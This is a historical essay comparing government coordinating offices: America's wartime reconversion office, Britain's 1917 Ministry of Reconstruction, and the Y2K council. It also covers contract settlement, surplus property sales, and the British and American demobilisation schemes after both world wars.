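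Gropman relies here on Herman Somers's *Presidential Agency* (1950), the main study of the office, which found that agencies never seriously challenged the office's decisions on reconversion. That is true of the ruling itself, which survived the Army's appeal to the president. The historian Paul Koistinen argues instead that Byrnes generally sided with the military to delay reconversion. The manpower condition gives Koistinen some support, because it let an ally of the Army block any application. Nelson won the formal decision, but he lost his job and the programme lost much of its effect.

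*Postlude to War* concludes that the programme added very few finished goods before the war ended, though the preparations helped factories change over faster afterwards. Byrnes's ruling did end an argument that Nelson and the Army could not settle, and it let the government slow down or speed up as the war changed.

### The office after Byrnes

Byrnes left in the spring of 1945. Fred Vinson, who had earlier replaced him at the stabilization office, succeeded him and served until July, when President Truman gave the job to John Snyder, a St. Louis banker and old army friend. The Act gave Snyder firmer legal authority than Byrnes had had for most of the war, but agencies no longer treated the director as the president's deputy. TIME reported that several of the ablest staff were leaving with Byrnes and Vinson, and that nobody expected Snyder to earn the nickname "Assistant President", which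 both predecessors had earned.

Somers's account of the office's origins helps explain the change. In his view, Roosevelt needed the office because only a president could make decisions that bound so many agencies, and he was too busy with the war to make them all. The director therefore had only as much power as the president chose to delegate. Roosevelt told a friend that, with Byrnes in place, he finally had the leisure to sit down and think.

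Truman, by contrast, had Snyder, budget director Harold Smith and White House lawyer Samuel Rosenman jointly recommend which war agencies to close (Lee, 2022, *Presidential Management and Budgeting from War to Peace*). He also relied more on his Cabinet. In February 1946 Smith warned him that Cabinet committees tended to produce compromises between departments instead of good policy. Later that month Truman told Smith that he was reading as many as 30,000 words of memoranda a night. Smith wanted a larger role for his own bureau, so he had a reason to describe the White House as disorganised. Still, Truman's complaint suggests that many of the problems Byrnes had once handled were reaching the president again.

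In 1945 Krug wanted to end the War Production Board's remaining controls, arguing that the board had no power to manage a peacetime economy. Officials trying to hold down prices wanted to keep some controls so that scarce materials would go into cheap consumer goods. The director took the question to Truman, who asked Krug to keep the necessary controls for a while. A new agency then took over about 60 of the board's orders. Byrnes would probably have settled the dispute himself, though Krug's objection was partly legal, and a director could not give the board new powers.

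Snyder had Truman's confidence, so access to the president was not the whole problem. Victory over Japan had also removed the strongest reason for agencies to give way, and the government was quickly dropping the controls that the office had coordinated. The office still grew, from 16 people in November 1944 to 146 in May 1946. Truman abolished it that December, six months before the Act was due to expire, but kept its last director, John Steelman, as an adviser in charge of the remaining reconversion planning.

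### Britain's Ministry of Reconstruction

The British government had tried to plan a return to peace a generation earlier, with a much weaker office. A committee on reconstruction had existed since 1916, and in 1917 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, chaired it himself. When the New Statesman's *Reconstructing Britain* (1917) appeared that August, the public still did not know what the committee had planned. The government responded with a bill to create a Ministry of Reconstruction under Christopher Addison, a doctor and Liberal politician.

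The government wanted the ministry to have little power. Viscount Sandhurst, who presented the bill to the House of Lords on August 8, 1917, said the department would be "mainly advisory" (Hansard, 1917). The minister would appoint committees, collect information from other departments and draw up schemes for the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers who ran the war. Another department would then carry out the schemes. Sandhurst hoped the ministry would at least stop departments from working on the same problem without knowing it. The minister could use another department's legal powers only if the government issued a formal order allowing it, and then only alongside that department.

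Many members of the Lords objected even to this. The Marquess of Salisbury had served on the earlier committee and had seen how easily work on reconstruction overlapped. He argued that coordinating ministers was the prime minister's job, and that Addison would be no more than a "glorified Under-Secretary". He warned that trying to take housing away from the Local Government Board would cause friction and waste. The Marquess of Crewe compared the new minister to a cuckoo laying eggs in other departments' nests.

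Salisbury also wanted to keep the ministry away from reforms he thought could wait, such as education, voting and the drink laws. The original bill covered problems that might arise "after" the war. The Lords changed this to those that might arise "out of" it, to stop the minister from experimenting with "pet subjects", as *Dr. Addison* (1917), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, called them.

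They also tried to control any transfer of powers. Evening Post's *Ministry of Reconstruction* (1917) reported that Salisbury won a vote, 24 to 22, to require both Houses to approve each order in advance. Hansard (1917) records a compromise in the debate of August 15, under which an order would take effect immediately but either House could ask for its cancellation within forty sitting days. Another peer wanted to exclude commerce, industry and agriculture, but withdrew his amendment after seeing how few supporters had turned up.

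Despite the narrower wording, the ministry covered many subjects. Its committees looked at coal, forestry, women's employment and relations between workers and employers, among other things. The Online Books Page's *Great Britain. Ministry of Reconstruction* lists ministry publications on subjects including town planning, business management and the teaching of classics. Because the ministry had no programme to run, it had little reason to decide which problems mattered most.

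Its plans had mixed results. The Whitley committee, which had begun its work before the ministry existed, proposed permanent councils of employers and workers. The Ministry of Labour took up the idea, and dozens of industries formed councils, but most of the large industries where conflict was worst did not. Officials still cite the 1918 report of Lord Haldane's committee on the organisation of government, but ministers acted on little of it at the time. The war also ended sooner than many planners had expected. Businesses wanted government controls lifted, and ministers removed many of them quickly, so plans that depended on controlling scarce materials were of little use.

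The Ministry of Reconstruction closed in 1919. Housing made the most progress, largely because Addison gained the power to act on his own advice. In January 1919 he took over the Local Government Board, the department Salisbury had expected him to quarrel with, and later that year he became the first minister of health. His Housing Act of 1919 subsidised council house-building. The government had promised 500,000 homes, but the Treasury cut the programme in 1921 and builders completed only about 213,000. The Ministry of Reconstruction had helped prepare the policy but had no power to start the building or protect its funding.

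### The Year 2000 council

Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. It was clear when programs would fail, but not how many. Fixing the problem meant checking millions of programs and the chips inside equipment, most of which belonged to private companies and local governments.

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order on February 4, 1998. John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, chaired the council, which had a small staff and representatives from more than 30 federal agencies. Each agency remained responsible for its own systems. Koskinen could call people together and report to the president, but he could not order a power company to test its equipment.

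Inside the federal government, he had help from people with more power than he had. The budget office collected progress reports from every agency and published them. A House subcommittee chaired by Stephen Horn gave agencies letter grades, which newspapers readily reported. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, so agencies could not easily blame a lack of funds. By mid-December 1999 the agencies reported that almost all of their roughly 6,000 most important systems were ready.

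For the rest of the economy, the council formed about 25 working groups, each covering a sector such as electricity, telephones, banking or health care. A federal agency that already dealt with the sector usually led its group, and trade associations surveyed their own members. In electricity, for example, the Energy Department asked the industry's reliability council to track utilities' progress. Working through these organizations meant that Koskinen did not have to build a large staff, and companies were more willing to answer people they already knew. During 1999 the council published four summaries of the results, partly to push slow industries and partly to stop the public from panicking and hoarding cash or food.

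At first, many companies said nothing about whether their products were ready, even when they had found a fix that others needed, because they could be sued if they turned out to be wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Clinton signed on October 19, 1998, gave them some protection. Anyone suing over an inaccurate statement about readiness now generally had to prove that the company had known it was false, had meant to deceive or had been reckless about the truth. The Act also let competitors share information about the problem without breaking antitrust law, and it kept answers to special government surveys confidential. It did not protect a company whose product failed. A separate law in 1999 gave companies time to repair faults before customers could sue, and limited some damages.

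The new year brought few serious failures. A Pentagon system for processing data from spy satellites broke down, and some smaller systems showed wrong dates or delayed payments, but power, telephones and banks kept working. Many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The Commerce Department had estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Countries that had started late and spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, as did many small American businesses that had done nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the worldwide spending had been unproductive or misdirected.

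Koskinen and other defenders replied that programmers had found and fixed real faults, many of which would have stopped systems from working. Poorer countries depended less on computers, and those that started late could copy repairs that others had already worked out. These are good reasons not to compare Russia's spending directly with America's, but they do not explain why small businesses that did nothing had little trouble. Most likely, repairs mattered a great deal for large, old and connected systems, such as those that paid pensions or moved money between banks, while many smaller users could safely have waited and fixed whatever broke. Officials also had a reason to do too much, since the public would blame them for a blackout but not for an unnecessary test.

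The council's own effect is harder to judge. Banks and utilities would have lost heavily from a failure, and many had started repairs before 1998. Bank regulators could also examine banks and order them to act. The council probably helped most with sharing information, which companies had been withholding for fear of lawsuits. It closed in 2000, as planned, after publishing a final report.

### What orders, advice and persuasion could do

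Byrnes could make the Army and Navy accept a decision they disliked, which neither Addison nor Koskinen could do. His orders worked best for disputes between agencies over resources that the government already controlled, and did little for problems outside the government. During the war, unions had promised not to strike, and a federal board had settled their disputes with employers. The promise lapsed when Japan surrendered, and strikes followed. The reconversion office could give orders to every agency involved, but it had no power to order steelworkers back to work. Truman asked the unions to renew the promise, then called a conference of unions and employers in November 1945, which ended without a way to settle the disputes.

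Because their role was advisory, Addison's committees could explore subjects that no department was handling. The ministry could also bring in employers, union members and academics before ministers had committed themselves to a policy. But departments could ignore the results, and the ministry could not make ministers choose between its proposals or fund them. Giving Addison his own department did more for housing than any change to the reconstruction ministry's legal wording.

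Unlike Byrnes and Addison, Koskinen had a deadline that nobody could dispute or postpone. Byrnes had to judge when the war was close enough to its end, and Addison's committees guessed wrong. The companies Koskinen dealt with also stood to lose money if their computers failed, so he mostly had to help them do what was already in their interest. That kind of persuasion would be much weaker if a company profited from delay and the harm fell on other people. Even for the computer problem, Congress had to change the law before many companies would talk openly.

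## Settling war contracts and selling surplus property, 1944 to 1946

In 1944 Congress created the Office of Contract Settlement to oversee payments to firms whose war orders the government had cancelled, and the Surplus Property Board to make the rules for selling goods and factories the military no longer needed. Both came under the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. By the end of 1945 officials had settled most of the cancelled contracts, but they had sold less than a quarter of the surplus they had taken in.

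### Why a cancelled contract could stop a factory

The government made more than 350,000 war contracts with some 40,000 firms, and those firms made many more with their own suppliers. According to *Postlude to War*, this work tied up much of industry's cash and credit in materials and half-finished parts. The government paid quickly for goods it received, but when it cancelled an order, it paid only after officials had worked out exactly what it owed. Until then, a firm might be unable to buy materials for civilian goods or pay its suppliers.

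Government-owned machines and unfinished weapons parts filled many factory floors. Even a firm with plenty of cash could not restart civilian production there until it bought them or the government took them away.

When the First World War ended, the government cancelled contracts abruptly, left its stock on contractors' premises, arranged no loans, and paid claims slowly or refused them, according to Steinmeyer's *Disposition of Surplus War Property* (1969). Manufacturers remembered this. Early in 1944, Time reported businessmen's warnings that a rush of cancellations could paralyse industry just as millions of people needed new jobs.

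### How a settlement worked

At first the Army, the Navy and other purchasing agencies each developed their own rules for cancelled contracts. In November 1943 they began working out common rules on a joint board. Baruch and Hancock included most of the board's conclusions in their report on reconversion, and Congress adopted similar policies in the Contract Settlement Act, which became law on July 1, 1944.

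After a cancellation, the contractor filed a claim with the agency that had placed the order, and a trained team from that agency negotiated a settlement. Government auditors reviewed the settlement only afterwards, and only for fraud. This limit ended a dispute over how much power the Comptroller General, Congress's chief auditor, should have over settlements. An early Senate bill also proposed freeing officials from personal liability except for fraud. An official who might have to pay for an honest mistake would have had good reason to delay.

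Before a claim was settled, the agency could pay part of it in advance, lend to the firm or guarantee a loan. A company with many contracts could settle them together, and the Act also provided for settlements with subcontractors. Contractors who objected to a decision could appeal within the agency and then to a separate appeal board. Once a firm had listed the government property in its plant, the government had 60 days to remove it. The Office of Contract Settlement trained both officials and company staff in the procedure.

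The largest wave of cancellations came with Japan's surrender, and the War Department cancelled 70,848 contracts in August 1945. By the end of the year, agencies had settled about 83 percent of the 303,000 contracts cancelled during the war, leaving 52,000. They had settled only about half of the $64 billion in claims, because the largest and most complicated cases took longer. The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion's *Production Moves Ahead* (1946) reports that 40 large companies held three-quarters of the $28 billion still unsettled at the end of February 1946.

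Advances and loans to contractors came to only $2.5 billion at the end of 1945, and *Postlude to War* judges that they more than met firms' needs. Fewer than 6 percent of requests to clear a plant took longer than 60 days. These figures come from the government's own accounts and measure speed better than value for money. A team could agree to a generous sum, and the auditors could not reopen the settlement unless they found fraud.

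### The dispute over what surplus sales were for

Roosevelt first dealt with surplus property by executive order, creating the Surplus War Property Administration in February 1944. James Byrnes, who ran its parent office, chose the Texas cotton merchant Will Clayton to lead it. Clayton set policy with a staff that never exceeded 55. Four existing agencies handled sales within the United States: the Treasury sold consumer goods; the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, sold factories and machinery; the Maritime Commission sold ships; and the War Food Administration sold food.

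Clayton wanted Congress to wait until he had more experience before passing a law. When senators insisted on one, he proposed a single administrator with wide discretion, and most agencies that Congress consulted preferred his bill. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney told him they disagreed about the purpose of the sales. Clayton wanted to sell quickly at the best price, as any owner would, while the Senate committee wanted the sales to stimulate business throughout the country. Another senator proposed keeping durable goods off the market for five years so that factories would have customers for new ones.

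The House voted for one administrator and the Senate for an eight-member board, and after three weeks of negotiation they settled on a three-member board. The U.S. Code dates the resulting Surplus Property Act to October 3, 1944, though *Postlude to War* puts it in November. Steinmeyer counts twenty objectives in the Act, including full employment, stronger small businesses, more family farms, fair prices and a good return for the government.

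The Act also set the order in which buyers could claim property:

1. Federal agencies.
2. State and local governments, and schools, hospitals and other institutions that relied on taxes or did not operate for profit.
3. Veterans, farmers and small businesses.

Surplus land had a separate priority list, with former owners and tenants ahead of veterans. To prevent monopolies, the Attorney General had to review the sale of any plant that had cost more than $1 million, according to Steinmeyer (*Postlude to War* gives $10 million). Before selling large plants in some industries, including aluminium and steel, officials also had to send Congress a report and then wait 30 days.

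Clayton told Byrnes in September that he would not serve under such a law. He objected mainly that a board would spread responsibility too thinly to work. Roosevelt signed the Act but said that its confused methods and restrictions might delay reconversion. Clayton submitted his resignation the next day and stayed until December.

### From a board to a single agency

The board did not have all three members until January 20, 1945, more than three months after the Act became law. The chairman, Guy Gillette, had just lost his Senate seat. The other members were a former governor of Connecticut and an Army officer whose wife was a Democratic Party official. The three often disagreed. In March, Gillette abstained while the other two appointed an administrator, and in June they delegated most of the board's work to that administrator, again by a vote of two to nothing.

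The law was hard to apply. The board once asked eight members of Congress who had helped draft it to explain its preference for veterans, and received nine opinions because one member changed his mind. By June the board had issued only seven of the 21 basic regulations the selling agencies needed. The Treasury and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation could not sell some kinds of equipment without the rest.

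Gillette resigned in May. As a senator he had supported a board, but he now concluded that one person should be in charge. On July 17, 1945, President Truman asked Congress to replace the board with a single administrator. *Postlude to War* says that Congress passed the bill the same day, but Steinmeyer traces it through both houses in September. Stuart Symington, a Missouri businessman who had replaced Gillette as chairman, became the sole administrator.

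Sales remained slow. In October 1945 the agencies sold only 1.5 percent of a stock that had cost nearly $7 billion. Symington could set policy but had to persuade the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to follow it, and he complained that its officials closed large deals easily while haggling over small plants. The job of selling consumer goods had passed from the Treasury to the Commerce Department that spring, then to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in the autumn, and each move required new offices and staff. By the end of the year the agencies had taken in property that had cost $12.9 billion and sold $2.9 billion of it. About a third of the unsold property was aircraft that nobody would buy.

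Truman finally put rule-making and selling in one agency. An executive order of January 31, 1946 merged Symington's office with the War Assets Corporation, the lender's new sales subsidiary, and on March 25 the War Assets Administration replaced both. Sales were already rising. Excluding unsaleable aircraft, the agencies disposed of about as much in the first quarter of 1946 as in the whole period before it. By the end of September they had cleared nearly half of the property they had received, though this included $3.9 billion of aircraft sold for scrap.

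The merger probably helped, but the new agency grew from 26,000 employees to 37,000 in its first three months, and its staff turnover was about 100 percent a year. The economist James Allen Cook visited its office in Richmond, Virginia, in June, July and August 1946 and met a new director each time.

### What the government recovered

By the end of 1948 the government had received a little over $4 billion for domestic surplus that had cost nearly $27 billion, or just under 15 percent. On the property it could sell, it recovered about 28 percent. Both figures make the sales look worse than they were, because officials recorded everything at its wartime price, so a worn-out truck that had cost $3,000 stayed on the books at $3,000. The records were also unreliable. House investigators found that the agency's total for sales through 1945 varied by as much as $40 million from one quarterly report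 to another.

Factories brought a better return, at least at first. By March 31, 1946, the government had sold 208 war plants for $271 million, or 58 percent of their cost. Buyers took the best plants first, and many of the remaining ones were badly located or had been designed to make products that few civilians needed.

Plant sales were also the government's best chance to increase competition. Before the war, one company, Alcoa, had produced all the country's new aluminium, and during the war it also ran most of the government's new aluminium plants. In 1945 officials cancelled its leases on seven of them, and Symington then persuaded Alcoa to let a rival, Reynolds Metals, use its patents. The government leased plants to Reynolds and the industrialist Henry Kaiser. By the Korean War Alcoa's share of production had fallen to 50 percent, with 30 percent for Reynolds and 20 percent for Kaiser,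 although Alcoa was still larger than it had been in 1945.

Officials made less effort to promote competition when they sold the Geneva steelworks in Utah, the largest steel plant built during the war. The plant had cost about $200 million, and U.S. Steel, which had designed and run it, bought it and its stock of materials in 1946 for $47.5 million. The Justice Department's antitrust division had advised against the sale, but Attorney General Tom Clark approved it. Before the sale was complete, a smaller company, Colorado Fuel and Iron, offered to match U.S. Steel's terms if it could pay most of the price through a 30-year mortgage. Steinmeyer found no sign in the agency's files that anyone considered the offer.

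The War Assets Administration calculated that the 250 largest companies had received 62 percent of the plants by June 1946. These companies had held 65 percent of industrial capacity before the war and had run 79 percent of the government's war plants. Another count, given to a House committee, put their share of the sales at 70 percent. On either count, the sales did little to reduce the power of large companies.

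### How much the structure explains

*Postlude to War* attributes much of the difference between the two programmes to the difficulty of selling surplus, which seems right. Contractors wanted to be paid and the government wanted them to start hiring, so both favoured quick settlements. But groups had conflicting interests in the surplus. Veterans wanted cheap trucks, manufacturers feared competition from used goods, and cities, farmers and small firms each wanted first choice. Officials also had to find and value hundreds of thousands of kinds of goods, many of which had no civilian use.

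Equipment that contract settlement officials cleared from factories often became surplus for someone else to sell. When Symington complained about slow sales, the head of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation replied that his staff had put clearing plants first since Japan's surrender. Some of the success in contract settlement therefore came from work that slowed surplus sales.

The surplus programme gives a better test of structure, because its leadership changed while its task stayed much the same. Having one person in charge was not enough to sell property quickly, since sales were slow under both Clayton and Symington. During Clayton's term the agencies sold only $83 million of the $552 million in property they received, although he was running a temporary office during the war while Congress rewrote its rules. The three-member board probably did its worst damage through delay. When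 Germany surrendered, the selling agencies still lacked many of the regulations they needed.

The division of work probably mattered more than the number of people at the top. Each agency settled the contracts it had placed, under rules that were ready more than a year before Japan surrendered. For surplus property, the military handed goods to a selling agency, which followed rules set by a third body. Gillette complained that the military sometimes sold goods without declaring them surplus.

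Steinmeyer concludes that the 1944 Act's priorities slowed sales but that the Act was workable, and that good administration mattered more than the law. Howard Bruce, who reviewed the programme for Truman in 1946, also thought the agency could meet the Act's requirements with enough staff and better procedures.

Some of the Act's conditions also lowered the price of what the government sold. Officials at first restricted the use of two wartime pipelines that carried oil to the East Coast, and the best sound bid was $66 million. In February 1947, after they agreed to let the buyer carry natural gas instead, a company paid $143 million, almost what the lines had cost to build. The change more than doubled the price but gave up some protection for oil supplies. Restructuring the agency could not have settled whether the higher price or the protection mattered more.

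## Moving soldiers and war workers into civilian jobs

Clearing the factories made room for civilian production, but in 1945 many of the workers it needed were still in uniform or on war payrolls. Britain had to release a huge army twice in thirty years and did so under nearly opposite rules, which makes its two attempts useful to compare. The United States released an even larger force after 1945, and its record offers evidence on how much placement offices contribute when employers are already short of workers.

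### Britain's first plan: industry's needs first

The War Office began planning for demobilisation in the middle of the First World War. Its draft plan of November 1916 assumed that 20,000 men would leave the army each day, according to the Modern Records Centre's *Demobilisation and recovery*. By late 1917 officials had decided to release men by occupation, in the order that the peacetime economy needed them.

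Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France, objected that October. He predicted that soldiers would watch each departure jealously and compare it with their own claims (Butler 2018, *The British Soldier is no Bolshevik*). The Army Council replied that the economy had to come first. It expected the scheme to help keep order, because anyone who misbehaved would go home later.

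The scheme first released "demobilisers", who would help to release everyone else. Next were "pivotal men", whose return would create work for others, then "slip men", who had a paper slip showing that a job was waiting, and then the rest. But the slip men had often joined the army late in the war, so the scheme sent many soldiers home after months of service while many others who had served for years had to wait.

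*Demobilisation Instruction No. 1*, on The Long, Long Trail, a website about the British Army in the First World War, gives the rules for filling each party of men going home in January 1919. Half the places went to regular soldiers with at least two years left to serve and to men who had just re-enlisted. Only 10 percent went by length of service overseas. Most of the remaining 40 percent went by occupation or job offer, and coal miners got half of those places if enough of them were available. The Long, Long Trail adds that the job offer could come from any employer, even one who had never employed the soldier. This gave an advantage to soldiers with helpful friends in business.

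On January 3, 1919, soldiers at Folkestone, more than 10,000 by some reports, refused to board ships for France and marched to the town hall. The military authorities released those who had job contracts, gave others an extra week to complete their paperwork and ordered the rest back to duty. Strikes began at Dover within a day, and army drivers took their case to Whitehall. Butler conservatively estimates that more than 52,000 soldiers, about 1.5 percent of the men under arms, struck in the week after Folkestone.

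At the end of the month, supply troops at Calais, who also resented their long hours and poor camps, stopped work. Other soldiers surrounded the camp with machine guns, and the strike ended without shooting. Haig wanted to execute the leaders, but Winston Churchill, who had become secretary of state for war on January 10, would not allow it, and the leaders went to prison.

Some ministers and generals feared a revolution like Russia's. Butler concludes that they misread the strikes and that most of the men simply wanted to go home. The army had not been especially slow to release them, since more than 330,000 officers and men had left by the end of 1918. Newspapers complained about delay, but soldiers resented the order of release, which faster shipping would not have fixed.

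### Churchill's change of rule

Churchill settled on a new rule within a week of taking office. Men could leave if they had enlisted in 1914 or 1915 (about 2.2 million men), were over 37, or had three or more wound stripes. Most who had joined later had to stay in the armies occupying enemy territory, with more pay and extra leave. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, at first rejected the plan, partly because it continued conscription. Before announcing it, Churchill also won over Lord Northcliffe, whose *Daily Mail* had been among the army's fiercest critics.

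Churchill told the House of Commons on March 3, 1919 that the old system had looked "very like favouritism" to the ordinary soldier (Hansard 1919). He said the new one would release three men out of four and pay the fourth double. Nearly 1.8 million had already left, and more than 25,000 were leaving each day, faster than the planners of 1916 had assumed.

The break with the old system was less complete than Churchill suggested. The new rule decided who could leave, but eligible men still went home in the order of their industrial groups. The next day, an MP complained in Parliament that men in their forties were still waiting in France while younger men left. Churchill, who had just said that releases followed industrial class, answered that length of service, age and wounds were the only considerations (Hansard). In May he admitted that some men with shorter service had gone home first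 (Hansard).

Under the new rule, a soldier could tell from his own record whether he would be released or kept, without having to know an employer or trust an official. No later strike matched the one at Calais, though smaller protests continued for months. The rule was not the only reason, since higher pay, friendlier newspapers and the departure of the longest-serving men must also have helped.

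### Bevin's plan of 1944

The British government started planning its next demobilisation in 1941, and the officials responsible wanted above all to avoid a repeat of 1919. According to the official history, *Manpower* (Parker 1957), the earlier scheme had failed partly because people abused it and partly because it was inherently unfair. In November 1942 a committee of officials proposed basing release on a combination of age and length of service.

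Ministers returned to the plan in 1943, when it became likely that Germany would fall well before Japan. One committee wanted to treat married men with children as if they were five years older and to give extra credit for current service overseas. Critics pointed out that the overseas credit would exclude divisions that had fought throughout the African campaign and had since come home. The Ministry of Labour, under the former union leader Ernest Bevin, proposed leaving out both. The government adopted this simpler version and published it in September 1944, more than seven months before Germany surrendered.

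Bevin's rule treated every two months of service as one extra year of age. It amounts to a simple sum:

release score = age in years + (months served ÷ 2)

Men with higher scores left earlier. A man of 22 with four years' service scored 22 + 24 = 46, and a man of 40 with one year's service scored 40 + 6 = 46, so both were in the same release group. Men aged 50 or over and married women could leave before everyone else.

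This was Class A. A much smaller Class B allowed the government to bring back workers for urgent reconstruction, especially housebuilding, before their turn. In exchange for early release, these men received three weeks' paid leave instead of eight, had to take the job the ministry chose, and could be recalled to the army if they left it. Class B release was voluntary and could not start until Class A releases had begun. The plan met some of industry's needs while giving the men who stayed behind less reason to envy those who left early.

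Suppose two soldiers are waiting to go home in January 1919. One is a 24-year-old shop assistant who volunteered in September 1914. The other is a 26-year-old bricklayer who joined in January 1918 and has an offer from his old employer. Neither has been wounded.

| Rule | Shop assistant | Bricklayer | Who leaves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's needs, January 1919 | Competes for the 10 percent of places given for long service | Has priority, because building is an open trade and he has a job | Bricklayer |
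| Churchill's rule, February 1919 | Can leave, because he joined before 1916 | Has to stay, with higher pay | Shop assistant |
| Bevin's rule, 1944 | 24 + 26 = 50 | 26 + 6 = 32 | Shop assistant, unless the ministry offers the bricklayer a Class B release |

### How the second plan worked

Releases began on June 18, 1945. Japan surrendered three months after Germany, much sooner than the planners expected, and the government used the same scheme for the whole demobilisation. The Royal British Legion puts the number released by December 1946 at about 4.2 million, and other accounts give 4.3 million. At the end of June 1946, releases of men were about 47,000 ahead of schedule, while releases of women were about 12,000 behind (Evening Star's *Proceeding Apace* (1946)).

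A government survey of how demobilised people spent their clothing coupons gives an early check on the rule. MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* reports that of the 512 men interviewed in late 1945, 91 percent had left the forces in Class A and 8 percent in Class B. Almost four in five were 35 or older. Only 17 percent had no occupation, including men still on paid leave.

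Parker's claim that the scheme met little criticism is too generous. In September 1945, according to The Conversation, the president of the Trades Union Congress warned that holding men indefinitely could bring back the troubles of 1919. Felpham History Society (2025) notes disciplinary incidents in all the services that winter over the pace of release, and in January 1946 thousands of airmen went on strike at bases in India and elsewhere in Asia. These men were protesting mainly about speed, and a fair order of release did not make them content to wait. But the government never had to abandon its rule for that order, as it had in 1919.

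Britain also managed the movement of civilian workers. Under a second plan, published in November 1944, men aged 18 to 50 and women aged 18 to 40 would have to find work through an employment exchange, the government's local job office. Women with household responsibilities and older workers could leave war work even if their factory still needed them. People who had worked away from home for three or more years had priority for jobs nearer home. A 1944 law strengthened the right of people leaving the forces to return to their old jobs, and new advice offices were answering about 30,000 inquiries a week by late 1945. MPs worried that employers would find ways to avoid giving men over 40 their old jobs back (Hansard (1944)).

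This evidence does not show that the order of release affected how many people found work. Jobs were plentiful soon after both wars. Barry puts British unemployment at 1 percent in May 1920 and 23 percent a year later, and links the rise to the number of men released. But the forces had already shrunk from about 3.8 million to 900,000 by late 1919, months before unemployment began to climb. The end of the postwar boom, cuts in government spending and a national coal stoppage in the spring of 1921 are more likely causes. The 1919 rule change did much to restore order in the army, but it could not protect the released men from a slump two years later.

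### America's points system and its rush for home

American forces peaked at 12.3 million men and women. With victory near in Europe, the Army announced a points system for discharging soldiers. Soldiers earned a point for each month of service and another for each month overseas, five for each campaign star or decoration, and twelve for each child, up to three children. Unlike the system Bevin's ministry used, it gave credit for family and overseas service. At first an enlisted man needed 85 points to leave.

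After Japan surrendered, the Army kept lowering the number of points a soldier needed for discharge. *Postlude to War* says that pressure from soldiers, families and Congress pushed the military to release people much faster than its leaders had planned, until only the supply of transport limited the pace. The military had to give up its plan to keep a large force ready. About 8.5 million people left the military between Japan's surrender and the end of March 1946. When the Army slowed releases in January 1946, soldiers demonstrated in Manila, Frankfurt and other cities. As in Britain, publishing the rule for discharge did not stop protests about the pace.

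War workers lost their jobs even faster. More than 2.5 million left war work in the month after Japan surrendered. In the aircraft, ammunition and shipbuilding industries, employment fell almost 50 percent between May and August 1945.

### Who placed them

In February 1944, acting on the Baruch-Hancock report, President Roosevelt created a Retraining and Reemployment Administration to coordinate help for veterans and war workers. Its head, General Frank Hines, also ran the Veterans' Administration. Hines set up a committee in each state with members from the veterans' agency, the draft boards and the wartime manpower agency. State and local authorities were keen to help, and more than 2,700 local information centres for veterans eventually opened.

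*Postlude to War* concludes that the new administration accomplished little else. Its planning task was so broad that, as Hines recognised, other agencies with more staff and experience would do most of the work. The centres were still a sensible use of a weak office, since they could save a returning soldier from having to visit several agencies. But the office had no training places, benefits or jobs of its own.

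Existing agencies helped veterans return to civilian life. Draft boards, which had sent men into the forces, helped them reclaim their old jobs. The Veterans' Administration paid benefits and underwent a major reorganisation under its new head, General Omar Bradley. The United States Employment Service matched people with vacancies. According to the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, veterans filed about 4.4 million job applications at the service's local offices between Japan's surrender and the end of March 1946, and the service found work for 850,000 of them. That was about one job for every five applications, so most veterans who found work must have done so in other ways.

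The Employment Service had been a federal body only during the war. Congress wanted to return its offices to the states, but President Truman temporarily blocked this by refusing to sign a spending bill.

Congress gave veterans much more help than war workers. In June 1944 it passed the Servicemen's Readjustment Act, known as the GI Bill, which offered veterans help with education, guaranteed loans for homes, farms and businesses, and an unemployment allowance of $20 a week for up to a year. War workers had to rely on state unemployment insurance, which limited the weekly payment and the number of weeks. Federal employees and merchant seamen had no coverage. The president repeatedly asked Congress to improve unemployment benefits. The states had built up large reserves during the war, but opponents argued that each state should judge the needs of its own unemployed, and every proposal failed.

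### Unemployment in 1946 and the effects of the GI Bill

In August 1945 the reconversion office warned that 8 million people might be out of work by the following spring. Early in February 1946 it counted 2.7 million job seekers and thought there might be 3.6 million by the end of March. The official unemployment rate averaged 3.9 percent for 1946.

The GI Bill had some part in this, but too few veterans used its education benefits in the first months to make much difference. By the end of February 1946, only 167,000 of the millions who had recently left the forces were in school under the bill, and another 39,000 were training on the job. The number in college reached about a million that autumn. The unemployment allowance was more important at first. About 500,000 veterans drew it in the first week of 1946, and more than 1.6 million were drawing it by the middle of March. It let them look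 for suitable work instead of taking the first job offered, and most did not draw it for long.

The best evidence on the GI Bill's later effects concerns education. The economists John Bound and Sarah Turner compared men born in neighbouring years, whose chances of having served differed greatly, and found that military service and the GI Bill together substantially increased college education. Marcus Stanley estimated that the bill and its Korean War successor raised college attainment by about 15 to 20 percent among men born between 1921 and 1933, with the gains going mostly to men from better-off families. Turner and Bound also found that Black veterans from the South gained little, since segregated colleges there had few places for them. Many veterans would have gone to college without the bill, so counting everyone who used it overstates its effect.

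### Savings, pent-up demand and people who stopped looking

A rival explanation is that the American economy would have absorbed most of these people even without the placement offices. Wartime wages had been high and there had been little to buy. By the end of 1945 individuals held $145 billion and businesses $80 billion in cash, bank deposits and government bonds, nearly three times the total at the end of 1941. Private spending usually falls by $10 billion to $12 billion after a Christmas as busy as that of 1945, but in early 1946 it did not fall, because businesses were buying equipment and inventory and foreign countries wanted American goods. Employment outside farming rose by about 1.5 million in a single quarter, more than in any comparable period of the war.

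The other part of the explanation is that some 3 million women and young people left the workforce in the second half of 1945, and about 2 million veterans rested or dealt with family matters before looking for work. If half of those 3 million had kept looking for jobs and failed to find them, the February count of job seekers would have been 4.2 million instead of 2.7 million.

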